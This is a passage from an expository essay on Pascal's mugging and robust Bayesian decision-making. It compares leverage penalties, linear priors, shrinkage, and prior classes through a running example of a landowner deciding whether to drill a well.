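w × (100/X) × (X × u) = 100wu

The number of people has dropped out.

The leverage penalty still needs a complexity penalty. If saving N lives had a probability of exactly 1/N for every whole number N, each possibility would add one expected life, and the total would be infinite. Multiplying each probability by a factor that shrinks as the hypothesis gets longer should make the sum converge. Yudkowsky recommends combining the two penalties because he can't find a better solution.

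### Pascal's Muggle

If a claim has a prior of one in a googolplex, it seems that no evidence could make it believable. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a victim cites such a prior when refusing a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. The mugger then tears open the sky and shows himself at a control panel, but the victim still refuses. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, while human eyes send the brain roughly a megabit per second. The probability that the victim's neurons rearranged themselves by chance to fake the whole scene is also higher than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls this person a Pascal's Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books.

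The victim is a physicist, and a few days later a colleague finds simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. If the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and anyone alive today could help or hinder that. Under the leverage penalty, the physicist therefore has to reject the equations, however well they fit.

Yudkowsky replies that evidence can overcome the penalty much more easily at the scale of the universe we seem to live in. He supposes, very roughly, that the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the fate of all of it depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being in such a position is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around a room provides enough, because hardly anyone except an early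 human would see what an early human sees. On this reading, people can still believe they are important under the penalty, as long as their experiences are at least as rare as the influence they claim.

No human experience could be strong enough evidence to make a claim about 3↑↑↑3 lives believable, but evidence can still affect what a person does. If the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier when the mugger is honest, the probability rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. Multiplying this by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives a billion expected lives, so the victim pays. Raising the promise to 3↑↑↑4 lives would make no difference. Yudkowsky finds this a bit suspicious, since the victim pays while almost certain that the money will do no good.

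### Should influence lower a probability at all?

Some critics think the penalty alters the wrong part of the calculation. They would refuse the mugger in the alley because people who are known to pay attract liars. Once the sky has opened, they would pay, because the mugger has gone to far more trouble than five dollars would repay and lying no longer makes sense. This reasoning fits most people's reactions without requiring absurdly small probabilities. But a defender of the penalty can answer that, without the penalty, the harm of encouraging liars is negligible next to even a minute chance that 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake.

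A landowner could adopt a similar policy of ignoring neighbors' alarming stories, so that nobody has a reason to invent them. That is a good reason not to raise B to 0.05 when a neighbor mentions salt water. But the policy doesn't affect what lies under the clay, so it gives a landowner who already puts B at 0.05 no reason to drill.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, objects that the penalty makes people too pessimistic about ordinary large problems. What we do about global warming may affect hundreds of billions or trillions of future people, so the penalty would set the prior probability that we can do anything about it at around one in that number. Yudkowsky's arithmetic largely resolves this, because even a factor of a trillion takes only about 40 bits of evidence to overcome, and climate science supplies plenty of evidence about what emissions do. Gwern's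 other example, a universe with infinitely many people, is harder to answer. Every one of them could affect X others, so the counting argument would no longer show that influence is rare.

The argument also depends on how people should reason about their own place in the world, and *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* contrasts two assumptions about this. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whatever population exists, so your probability of being the one influential person among N is 1/N. Under the self-indication assumption, a world also gains weight in proportion to the number of people in it who might be you, so a world with N times as many people counts N times as much, which cancels the 1/N penalty.

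In the essay's example, a world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone in it may bet on which. Someone who cares about total winnings should bet on two people at odds of up to 2 to 1, because that bet pays out twice if it wins. The self-indication assumption gives the same odds. So people who think that twice as many lives matter twice as much, who are also the most exposed to muggers, have reason to use that assumption, which removes the penalty. They still have no clear case for paying, because for each huge world full of lying muggers there is a still larger one with more honest muggers, and the expected utility, like the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, doesn't converge.

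### The well with a leverage penalty

These puzzles don't arise for a well, because the population around it is small and finite, but it does matter who bears the loss. In the table, the total loss is always 1,000 and the base weight on B is always 0.05. The penalty divides that weight by the number of people harmed, and the weight removed from B goes to the ordinary-well hypothesis.

| Who bears the loss | Weight on B after the penalty | Expected utility of drilling | Better choice |
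|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neighbors, 1 unit each | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about +0.95 | drill |
| 10 neighbors, 100 units each | 0.005 | about −4 | don't drill |
| The landowner alone | 0.05 | −49.05 | don't drill |

When the loss falls on 1,000 neighbors, the penalty corrects the decision, which neither a threshold of 1 in 10,000 nor a cap of 100 on losses could do. But this requires dividing by the full 1,000. Hanson's argument establishes only an upper limit of 100/X, and at that limit B keeps a weight of 0.005 and the landowner still doesn't drill.

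The correction is also hard to keep once the landowner considers who owns the site. Suppose the district has 1,000 residents and one of them holds the deed. If B is true, the resident with power over everyone's water must be the one with the deed. If B is false, nobody has that power, and a randomly chosen resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding the deed. Holding the deed therefore multiplies the odds on B by 1,000, which is about 10 bits of evidence, and returns them to 1 to 19. Yudkowsky himself answers the Muggle objection this way.

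The landowner could keep the weight at 5 × 10⁻⁵ by treating the penalty as a fixed discount that evidence about ownership can't cancel. But that discount, like a threshold above 0.05, would hide the danger in a district where 0.05 was correct.

Hanson's argument fails when the landowner alone would suffer, because there are not many other people the landowner might have been. A commenter in the online discussion *Tactics against antipascal mugging* notes that it fails in the same way against a mugger who threatens one person with 3↑↑↑3 units of suffering. The person threatened is at worst one of two candidates, so being that person is only one bit of evidence against the threat. One bit would lower the landowner's odds on B from 1 in 19 to 1 in 38, and drilling would still have an expected utility of about −25.

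The penalty doesn't correct an error in the base weight, no matter who bears the loss. Dividing by 1,000 turns the 10⁻⁶ that the records support into 10⁻⁹ and the skewed 0.05 into 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the second figure is still 50,000 times the first. The expected loss is the base weight times the harm to each neighbor. With a base weight of 0.05, the landowner therefore stops drilling once each neighbor stands to lose more than about 20 units, rather than about a million units with the correct base weight.

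### Probabilities that shrink with the stake

Another commenter in the same discussion proposed basing the penalty on the size of the harm instead of the number of people. The first commenter replied that this is a separate claim about priors, to be judged on its own merits, because Hanson's argument is about where an observer is likely to be.

Gwern offers a different argument for a proportional penalty, based on how a mugger could exploit each alternative. If a person's probability for a promise falls more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can keep raising the offer until the person accepts. If it falls faster, the mugger can split the offer up, asking for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 at once and promising a small reward each time. The small promises are more believable, so a person who would refuse the single large offer accepts all the small ones. Only a probability that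 falls in exact proportion to the promise leads to the same decision whether or not the offer is split.

Under this linear prior, a reward of n has probability c/n for some constant c, so every offer has the same expected value, c. If c is too high, say 1.1 times the price, the person pays and the mugger fails to deliver. The person lowers c after each broken promise until the offers are no longer worth taking, which limits the total losses.

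A landowner who gives B a weight of 50/L, where L is the loss, has a linear prior. The weight is 0.05 when the loss is 1,000 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ when it is 10 million, so the expected loss is 50 in both cases. Exaggerating the disaster doesn't raise the expected loss, but the constant of 50 is already about 50 times too high for drilling to be worthwhile, so the landowner never drills. Gwern's agent learns from broken promises because it accepts the offers, but a landowner who never drills gets no such correction.

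Gwern has no settled reason for starting with 1/n other than the behavior it produces. One suggestion is that 3↑↑↑↑3 is simple only in our usual notation, and that the shortest description of a number, averaged over all languages, might be as long as the number is large. Gwern invites someone to work this out formally. As it stands, the suggestion seems to support the wrong formula. Under the usual complexity prior, a description n bits long has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, which falls much faster than 1/n and would let the mugger split his offers.

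Some people adopt, without a deeper justification, a prior in which probability falls in proportion to the stake, with zero for infinite stakes. Philosophers call this the dogmatic response to recklessness. (It is unrelated to Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which keeps an agent on one policy by making it expect hell if it deviates.) The response doesn't contradict Beckstead and Thomas's proof, which takes the probabilities as given. A dogmatist will still act on a well-supported small chance of disaster, and rejects only arguments of the form "you can't rule it out."

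This penalty seems to suit the landowner's case, since the salt water story is an argument of the second kind, but its result depends on the unit of utility, which is arbitrary. With a loss of 1,000, the rule divides 0.05 by 1,000 to get 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the landowner drills even when nobody else is at risk. If a good well instead has a utility of 0.01 and a ruined aquifer −10, the ratio of the stakes is the same, but the rule divides 0.05 by only 10. B keeps a weight of 0.005, and the landowner doesn't drill. To avoid this dependence on units, the dogmatist has to pick a reference stake, and that choice can settle the decision.

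Critics usually object that dogmatism works backwards from the decisions we would like to make to the beliefs that would justify them. Its defenders reply that Occam's razor is open to the same objection. If every sequence of 100 coin tosses was equally probable at the start, then even after 99 heads the last toss is still 50–50. To learn anything, we have to favor simple patterns from the outset, and using experience to justify that would be circular. The defenders conclude that we may choose a starting assumption because it is useful.

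But many assumptions are useful enough for learning. A person could favor simpler hypotheses, make an exception by giving extra weight to a single complicated one, and still learn about coins, weather and nearly everything else as well as anyone. The landowner's prior fits this description, since it is sensible about everything except salt water.

### Shrinking estimates toward ordinary experience

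GiveWell, which evaluates charities, instead derives a penalty from past experience. Its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, begins with a website that ranks beers. The site treats each beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66, so three five-star reviews bring a beer only to about 3.97, while a hundred bring it to 4.88.

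The same idea works for estimates of how much good an action will do. Suppose that the values of past actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone now estimates the value of a new action at X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes' rule gives an average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

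adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (s² + 1)

For a claim as unreliable as a mugger's, Karnofsky sets the error s equal to the estimate X, which makes the adjusted value X/(X² + 1). This value peaks at 0.5 when X is 1, then falls as X grows, to about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000.

Suppose the landowner assumes that the value of ordinary decisions has a standard deviation of one good well, and treats the neighbor's story as an estimate that drilling is worth −1,000 good wells, with an error of 1,000. The adjusted value is about −0.001 good wells, so the story gives the landowner almost no reason to avoid drilling.

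The formula does this by replacing the landowner's prior with one that practically excludes B. In a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less probable than the mean, and a ruined aquifer is a thousand standard deviations away. Critics have objected that ordinary experience doesn't justify such confidence that nothing extreme will happen. GiveWell notes that the method also works for log-normal distributions, which make extreme values more likely, when applied to the logarithms of the values. But the mean of a log-normal distribution is higher than its median, so converting back from logarithms gives large claims more influence than the simple formula implies.

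If the landowner's own beliefs serve as the prior, the adjustment makes matters worse. The landowner assigns a probability of 0.05 to a loss of 1,000 and 0.95 to a gain of 1, so the prior value of drilling has a mean of −49.05 and a standard deviation of about 218. Suppose a geologist estimates that drilling is worth +1, and the landowner treats the prior as a normal distribution and assumes the estimate has a standard error of 218. The adjustment then shrinks a sound estimate halfway toward the mean of a bad prior, giving a value of about −24.

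Karnofsky admits that any particular prior is hard to justify. The beer site gives no reason for adding ten average reviews instead of one or a hundred, and a charity has no obvious comparison group. A deworming program might belong with other deworming programs, with health charities or with all altruistic spending, and nobody knows the average for any of them. The landowner does have a comparison group in the survey records, but a landowner who used them would already have replaced the 0.05 with 10⁻⁶.

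### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue to show how arbitrary it can look to keep adjusting a prior. Pascal now says that the chance of receiving x days of bliss is 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), rather than the same for every promise, so that no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ.

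The mugger replies that for every promise of x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently making the same promise. This cancels the 1/2ˣ, and the expected value becomes an endless sum of terms that approach a millionth of a day, so the sum is infinite. It remains infinite even if Pascal divides it by a quintillion to allow for the absurdity of the story. Pascal could switch to a probability that falls exponentially, but the mugger points out that Pascal would be choosing the new formula only because it lets him keep his wallet.

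A stranger then suggests a way out that leaves classical decision theory unchanged. If Pascal can't rule out a magical reward for handing over his wallet, he can't rule out an equally large one for keeping it. One of the mugger's friends might reward him for refusing. The mugger has mentioned only one of these remote possibilities, and once Pascal considers them all, they cancel. Unlike a probability threshold, this argument doesn't justify ignoring small risks in general. Driving a car is slightly more likely to worsen the climate than to improve it, so those possibilities don't cancel and the risk still counts.

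Yudkowsky had already rejected cancellation as a solution to his own version of the problem. Even if saving and killing 3↑↑↑3 people had exactly equal prior probabilities, the mugger's words would be at least slightly more likely on one hypothesis than on the other, and at those stakes the slightest difference is enough to determine the choice. Hiller and Hasan can answer that Pascal has no reason to think the total favors either side. Their stranger admits that if it did favor paying, Pascal should perhaps pay.

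In the well example, cancellation helps only if B and its mirror image have nearly equal weights. The mirror image is a rescue story in which drilling relieves a dangerous pressure and gains 1,000. If B has a weight of 0.05, the landowner drills only if the rescue story has a weight of at least 0.0491, which is within 2% of B's. A skewed prior gives the two stories unequal weights. If the rescue story gets 10⁻⁶ and B gets 0.05, almost nothing cancels, and on the stranger's own terms the landowner should not drill.

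Looking for the mirror image may still remind the landowner that B is no better supported than its opposite. The landowner would then do better to lower the probability of B than to raise the probability of the rescue story to match it.

### Surprise as a warning sign

The leverage penalty, the linear prior, Karnofsky's adjustment and the many-muggers reply each describe a prior, or a pattern of weights, that would serve the landowner better than the present one, but none of them provides a way to detect that the present one is wrong. Yudkowsky comes closest. If the sky really did open, he would say, "Guess I was wrong about that quadrillion to one thing," and rethink how he had arrived at the number, rather than multiply his tiny prior by the likelihood ratio. People with well-calibrated priors should almost never see strong evidence for something they had singled out in advance and given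 a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so seeing it suggests that either the prior or the apparent strength of the evidence is mistaken.

This commits him to an inconsistency, as the mugger in his dialogue points out. Suppose you would give the mugger's story one chance in a thousand after seeing the sky open, and you think the chance of seeing that is one in 10¹². By the laws of probability, the story must already have a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. Yudkowsky accepts the inconsistency on the grounds that nobody has the computing power to work out everything their beliefs imply, and says he would revise the prior only if the sky actually opened.

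The warning works when a prior is far too low, because the neglected hypothesis produces results that the person thought almost impossible. A prior of 0.05 on B is too high, but it rarely leads to surprises. Suppose a seismic test comes back clear 99% of the time if B is false and 9.9% of the time if B is true. Five clear tests have a probability of about 95% under the prior the records support and about 90% under the skewed prior, so neither landowner would be surprised by them. If B is the undetectable version, the two landowners would make identical predictions.

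The mistake would become obvious only across many wells. A landowner who assigned the same 0.05 probability of ruin to each of a hundred independent wells would expect about five ruined aquifers and about a 0.6% chance of none. But landowners who all share the skewed prior won't drill the wells needed to reveal the mistake.

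## Testing a decision against a class of priors

A landowner who can't tell whether a prior is wrong can still test how much the decision depends on it. In robust Bayesian analysis, an analyst replaces the single prior with a class of priors, works out the result under each one, and reports the range. If every prior in the class leads to the same choice, the landowner can act without settling which one is right. But the analyst normally builds the class around the prior already in use, and if that prior is badly skewed, they may all lead to the same wrong choice.

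### The ε-contamination class

People test a decision against a class of priors because nobody can state a prior exactly. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, quote Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective Bayesianism, who wrote that "any opinion (so much more the initial one) is only vaguely acceptable." They distinguish local methods, which measure how fast an answer changes as the prior moves slightly, from global methods, which compute the full range of answers over a neighborhood of priors.

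A common choice of neighborhood is the ε-contamination class. It contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is the base prior, ε is the share of it that the analyst thinks may be wrong, and q is any distribution from a chosen set. The statistician Peter Huber derived the range of posterior probabilities over this class in 1973, and Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, took up the same problem.

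Mixing two priors mixes their expected utilities in the same proportions. Drilling has a worst outcome of −1,000 and a best outcome of 1. If its expected utility under the base prior is E, and q can be any distribution, then over the whole class

lowest expected utility = (1 − ε)E − 1,000ε

highest expected utility = (1 − ε)E + ε

If the base prior gives B a weight of p, the weight over the class runs from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε. With ε = 0.05, the two base priors for the well give these ranges:

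| Base weight on B | Range of weights on B | Range of expected utility of drilling |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (the records) | about 10⁻⁶ to 0.05 | −49.05 to +0.999 |
| 0.05 (the skewed prior) | 0.0475 to 0.0975 | −96.6 to −46.5 |

For a landowner who starts from the records, drilling is the better choice under the base prior. But it becomes the worse choice under some priors in the class once ε exceeds about 0.001, and a terrible choice under the worst of them. The landowner should therefore check that the recorded wells resemble the site.

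A landowner who starts from the skewed prior is falsely reassured that refusing to drill is robust, because every prior in the class puts far more than the break-even weight on B. Contamination leaves B with at least 1 − ε of its original weight. That weight has to fall about fiftyfold before drilling becomes worthwhile, so refusing remains the better choice across the class until ε exceeds about 0.98, and few analysts would suspect that 98% of a prior was wrong.

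### Other ways of drawing the neighborhood

The false reassurance depends partly on the shape of the class. The total variation distance between two priors is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, which for the well is the difference between their weights on B. Sprungk (2020) points out in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* that the ε-contamination class is generally smaller than the set of all priors within a total variation distance of ε. Every prior in the contamination class keeps some weight on each hypothesis the original prior included, while a prior in the larger set may omit one of them.

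Watson and Holmes recommend a third kind of neighborhood for decisions, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the base prior gives B a weight of p and another prior gives it q, the divergence of the second from the first is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The table compares how large each neighborhood must be before it reaches the break-even weight.

| Neighborhood | Size needed around 10⁻⁶ | Size needed around 0.05 |
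|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.006 | 0.046 |

Within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the skewed prior, the weight on B ranges from 0 to 0.1, and under some of these priors the landowner should drill. Within a distance of 0.04, the weight ranges from 0.01 to 0.09, and the refusal to drill looks robust again. The analyst therefore has to suspect that almost all of the weight on B is a mistake before choosing a neighborhood large enough to reveal it. Even with the larger neighborhood, an analyst who reports only the worst case for drilling will miss the priors that favor it, because the worst case always has more weight on B than the base prior.

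### How evidence narrows the range

Huber's result also covers the range after new evidence. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give it in a convenient form. Let P be the posterior weight on B under the base prior, let k be ε/(1 − ε), and let r be P divided by the base prior's original weight on B. The highest posterior weight on B that any member of the class can give is

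(P + kr) / (1 + kr)

For the class around 10⁻⁶ with ε = 0.05, k is about 0.053. One clear seismic test divides the odds on B by ten, so r is about 0.1. The upper bound is then about 0.0052, which is also the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for a prior of 0.05. Further tests narrow both ranges.

| Clear tests | Expected utility of drilling, class around 10⁻⁶ | Expected utility of drilling, class around 0.05 |
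|---|---|---|
| 0 | −49.05 to +0.999 | −96.6 to −46.5 |
| 1 | −4.24 to about +1 | −9.7 to −4.0 |
| 2 | +0.47 to about +1 | −0.08 to +0.50 |
| 3 | +0.95 to about +1 | +0.89 to +0.95 |

Two clear tests are enough to make drilling the better choice under every prior in the first class, and three are enough in the second. So where a test can detect B, robust analysis requires only one more test than an ordinary calculation would for the landowner with the skewed prior.

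The table treats B as a single hypothesis. If B has several versions, r is the largest of their ratios, because all of q's weight can be on the version that fits the results best. Once the landowner adds an undetectable version of B to the list, r stays at about 1 after any number of clear tests, and the upper bound stays near 0.05. Drilling would then never be the better choice under every prior in the class, even if the landowner had started from the records.

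Analysts often avoid results like this by restricting q. Watson and Holmes mention allowing only single-peaked distributions, which suits an unknown quantity such as a length but means little for a list of competing explanations of the rock. The landowner could instead require that q give B no more than 10⁻⁴, the highest weight that well-informed readers of the records would accept. If the class is centered on a prior that gives B a weight of 10⁻⁶, the weight on B then never exceeds about 6 × 10⁻⁶, and drilling is the better choice under every prior in the class. But someone who can defend that limit can also use it to reject the 0.05 directly.

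Berger and Berliner also study a method that picks one prior from the class, the member under which the observed data were most probable. After one clear test, this is the member with the least weight on B, which is 0.0475 in the class around the skewed prior. Drilling then has an expected utility of about −4.0, compared with −4.24 under the skewed prior, so the method barely helps. If B is undetectable, the data are equally probable under every member, and the method cannot choose between them.

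### Brittleness

So far the class has varied only the weights on the hypotheses, not their predictions. If the predictions can vary too, the range may become too wide to be useful. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) begins with a case where this doesn't happen. A bag holds 102 coins, of which 101 are fair and one always lands on heads. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads, so the probability that it is the trick coin is 1/(1 + 101 × 2⁻¹⁰), or about 0.91. A person who thought the bag held 100 coins, and didn't know that the supposedly fair ones were very slightly biased toward tails, would get almost the same answer.

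Problems arise when the outcomes are decimal numbers rather than heads or tails. Owhadi and colleagues consider every model whose predictions lie within some small distance of the original model's. They prove that if an instrument records the data finely enough, the posterior estimates from these models span at least the whole range of values the original prior allowed. This holds however small the distance and however many data points there are. It requires only that the original model give very little probability to any very narrow interval, as most models of continuous quantities do.

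In one example, an observer wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and sees a single data point, at 0.5. The first model has a parameter θ, and the distribution shifts from the low end to the high end as θ rises from 0 to 1. The second model is the same except in a narrow gap around 0.5, where it cuts the probability by a factor of a billion for every θ below 0.999. The two models make nearly identical predictions overall. But given the point at 0.5, the first model gives an estimate of about 0.5, while the second rules out almost every θ except those near 1 and gives an estimate close to 1. A mirror-image model would give an estimate close to 0.

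The same method applies to the well example. Suppose a seismic instrument reports a reading to many decimal places, in a narrow interval that had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under both hypotheses. If we change the ordinary-well hypothesis so that this interval has a billionth of its former probability, and spread the remainder over other readings, no event's probability under that hypothesis changes by more than 1 in 10,000. Yet after the reading, a landowner who started with odds of one in a million on B now has odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favor.

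A second theorem concerns classes that fix some features of the prior and leave everything else open. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018) consider an analyst who specifies how the first k moments of the unknown distribution are likely to vary. (The first moment is the average, the second is the average of the squares, and so on.) Across this class, the highest and lowest posterior estimates of the average approach 1 and 0 as the measurements become finer. Specifying more moments doesn't prevent this, because infinitely many features remain free. Bayesian inference is robust when the analyst instead knows everything about the prior except a finite number of parameters.

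The worst members of these classes look contrived, since someone has to design each one around data already collected. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in any robust Bayesian analysis depends on the data, so this objection would count against the whole approach. They also show that excluding such priors has a drawback. In one example, the average prior estimate of a certain probability can be at most 0.5. They then require every distribution in the model to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value.

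If α is 1, every distribution predicts the data equally well, so nobody can learn anything from the data and the upper bound on the posterior estimate stays at 0.5. The bound rises to 0.8 if α is 2 and to about 0.99 if α is 10. When the limit applies to each data point separately, the effect compounds, so a factor of only 1.1 per point raises the bound to about 0.98 after 20 points.

The undetectable version of B is like the case where α is 1, since its rival predicts the same data and the weights never change. The theorems apply less strongly to the ordinary version if the landowner trusts the hypotheses' predictions to within a modest factor. Otherwise, the range of answers around either base prior becomes so wide that the analysis can't show that one of those priors is 50,000 times too high.

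### Stability

Sprungk proves that the posterior is stable under a different notion of a small change. If two priors use the same likelihoods, then

distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors

Here both distances are total variation distances, and Z is the average likelihood of the data under one of the priors, scaled so that no hypothesis has a likelihood above 1. A small error in the prior can therefore change the posterior only by a limited amount, but that limit rises as Z falls.

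The result is compatible with brittleness because Sprungk measures changes to the predictions differently. Owhadi and colleagues count two models as close if, for each hypothesis, their predictions are close overall across all possible data. The predictions can still differ greatly at the observed data. Sprungk holds the observed data fixed and compares how well the two models' hypotheses predict them, so a gap around the observed point counts as a large change. The classes that fix a finite number of features are also much larger than a small ball around one prior.

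The bound is of little use to the landowner when the data are surprising. The priors of 10⁻⁶ and 0.05 are 0.05 apart. After four warnings, each ten times as likely if B is true, the posterior probabilities of B are about 0.01 and 0.998. Sprungk's bound on the distance between them is about 2 at best, but no two probabilities can differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Sprungk notes that posteriors generally become more sensitive to the prior as data accumulate, even though, under suitable conditions, the posterior provably converges to the truth from any prior that allows for it. There is always a second prior that is very close to the first but gives no probability to a tiny region around the truth, and enough data will drive the two posteriors apart.

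Stable beliefs don't guarantee a stable decision either. Before any tests, Z is 1, and the bound implies that the landowners' weights on B differ by at most 0.1. The actual difference is only 0.05, but the best and worst outcomes of drilling differ by 1,001, so it changes the expected utility of drilling by about 50 and reverses the choice.

### Checking the prior against the data

An analyst can also look for signs that the base prior is wrong before building a class around it. Al-Labadi and Evans define prior–data conflict as the true value lying in the tails of the prior. A statistician checks for it by calculating whether the actual result would be very surprising under the prior. Al-Labadi and Evans show that certain inferences are robust when there is no conflict but may not be when there is, so they recommend checking for conflict before reporting any conclusions.

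These inferences use the ratio of a hypothesis's posterior probability to its prior probability. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. Which hypothesis has the most support on this measure doesn't depend on the prior weights. After one clear test, the ratio for B is 0.100 for a landowner who gave B a prior probability of 10⁻⁶ and 0.105 for one who gave it 0.05, so they agree almost exactly about the strength of the evidence. They still disagree about drilling, because that decision depends on the posterior probabilities themselves.

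A conflict check can reveal that a prior gives the truth far too little weight, as can the surprise that Yudkowsky treats as a warning sign. Suppose a test gives a warning 90% of the time if B is true and 1% of the time if it is false. If the prior probability of B is 10⁻⁶, the probability of three warnings in a row is less than two in a million, so seeing them is a clear sign that something is wrong. With a prior of 0.05, that probability rises to about 3.6%, and there is much less reason for alarm.

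The check has almost no chance of catching the landowner's actual mistake. If a prior gives 0.95 to the ordinary-well hypothesis, any set of results is at least 95% as probable under that prior as under the hypothesis alone. Results typical of an ordinary well therefore can't surprise this landowner much more than they would surprise someone certain that B is false. If B is undetectable, they surprise both equally.

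### Limiting the prior's influence

Some statisticians have tried to change how the posterior depends on the prior, so that even a terrible prior does no lasting harm. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification*, study a method that chooses the posterior ν by minimizing

n × (average loss under ν) + (1/β) × D(ν, prior)

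where n is the number of data points, the loss measures how badly each hypothesis fits them, β sets how fast the method learns, and D is a penalty for moving away from the prior. If β is 1, the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the result is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. That penalty is infinite for any ν that gives weight to a hypothesis the prior excluded, so no data can bring such a hypothesis back.

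Mildner and colleagues use a penalty with a maximum, M, such as the total variation distance. The loss term grows with the data but the penalty can't exceed M, so the average loss under the chosen posterior is at most M/(nβ) above the lowest achievable. Under further conditions, the posterior settles on the best-fitting hypotheses whatever the prior was, even if it was what they call severely misspecified, such as a prior that puts all its weight on hypotheses infinitely far from the truth. They apply the method to a well-known example by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, in which the true center of a distribution is 0 but the Bayesian posterior swings forever between two wrong values. With a bounded penalty, the posterior converges to 0.

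The landowner's prior isn't severely misspecified in this sense, since it gives 95% of its weight to the hypothesis that the records support. The new method would nevertheless change the decision very quickly. Let β be 1, let the penalty be the total variation distance, and let v be the new weight on B. A clear test with a factor of ten adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to B's loss, so after n clear tests the landowner minimizes

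2.3nv + |v − 0.05|

Each unit of weight taken off B subtracts 2.3n from the objective and adds 1. The minimum is therefore at v = 0 after a single clear test, even if B had started at 0.999999. A single warning would likewise raise B from one in a million to certainty. In a district where 0.05 was the correct weight, this landowner would drill after one clear test, although drilling would still have an expected utility of −4.24. A smaller β slows this shift, and Mildner and colleagues suggest a penalty that grows with the square root of n to keep the posterior from following the data too closely.

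Their theorems also require data that distinguish the better hypotheses from the worse ones. If B is undetectable, both hypotheses always have the same loss, so the penalty alone determines the minimum, which stays at v = 0.05.

### Combining several people's priors

The landowner could collect priors from several people and combine them instead of building a class around one prior. Suppose one adviser gives B a weight of 10⁻⁶, another 10⁻⁵, and a third, who believes the neighbor's story, gives it 0.05.

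| Rule | Combined weight on B | Expected utility of drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0167 | −15.7 |
| Median | 10⁻⁵ | +0.99 |
| Geometric mean | about 8 × 10⁻⁵ | +0.92 |

The geometric mean multiplies the three weights and takes the cube root. The outlier largely determines the ordinary mean, which is roughly 0.05 divided by three because the other two weights add almost nothing to the sum. With one adviser at 0.05, it would take 50 at 10⁻⁶ to bring the ordinary mean below break-even.

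*Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang, 2019) compares the ε-contamination class with a geometric version, which multiplies powers of the two priors instead of adding shares of them. It shows that when ε is small, the effect of ordinary contamination depends on how much the ratio between the two priors varies across hypotheses, while the effect of the geometric version depends on how much the logarithm of that ratio varies. The difference is large for the well, where the two priors' weights on B differ by a factor of 50,000 but their natural logarithms differ by only about 11. If the landowner mixes the skewed prior with the records' prior geometrically, the decision changes when the records' prior has a share of about 0.36, compared with 0.98 for ordinary mixing.

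The rules also respond differently to evidence. Suppose the three advisers see four warnings, which multiply everyone's odds on B by 10,000. If they update separately and then take the mean of their probabilities, they get 0.37, but if they take the mean before updating, they get 0.994. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 0.45 in either order.

But the geometric mean is vulnerable to low outliers. If one adviser gives B a weight of zero, the combined weight is zero whatever the others think. If two well-informed advisers put B at 0.05 and a reckless one puts it at 10⁻³⁰, the geometric mean is about 10⁻¹¹ and the landowner drills. The median stays at 0.05, so it does better in both examples.

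The outlier is sometimes right. Suppose the third adviser has seen unpublished drilling logs from the next farm, where one well in twenty hit salt water, while the other two have read only the survey records. Their agreement adds little evidence because they share a source, and the median discards the weight given by the only adviser who knows something new. The mean is justified if the landowner thinks each adviser is equally likely to have the right prior, because the laws of probability then require averaging the three weights.

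A landowner who trusts some advisers more than others should weight their priors accordingly. A 2% chance that the third adviser has the right prior is enough to make drilling a bad choice, because 2% of 0.05 is 0.001, the break-even probability. The landowner needs to ask how the third adviser arrived at 0.05. A 2% chance would be easy to justify if the adviser had used drilling logs, but not if the adviser was repeating a neighbor's story. If two of the three advisers had taken 0.05 from that story, the median would be 0.05 as well.

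## Choosing with a set of priors

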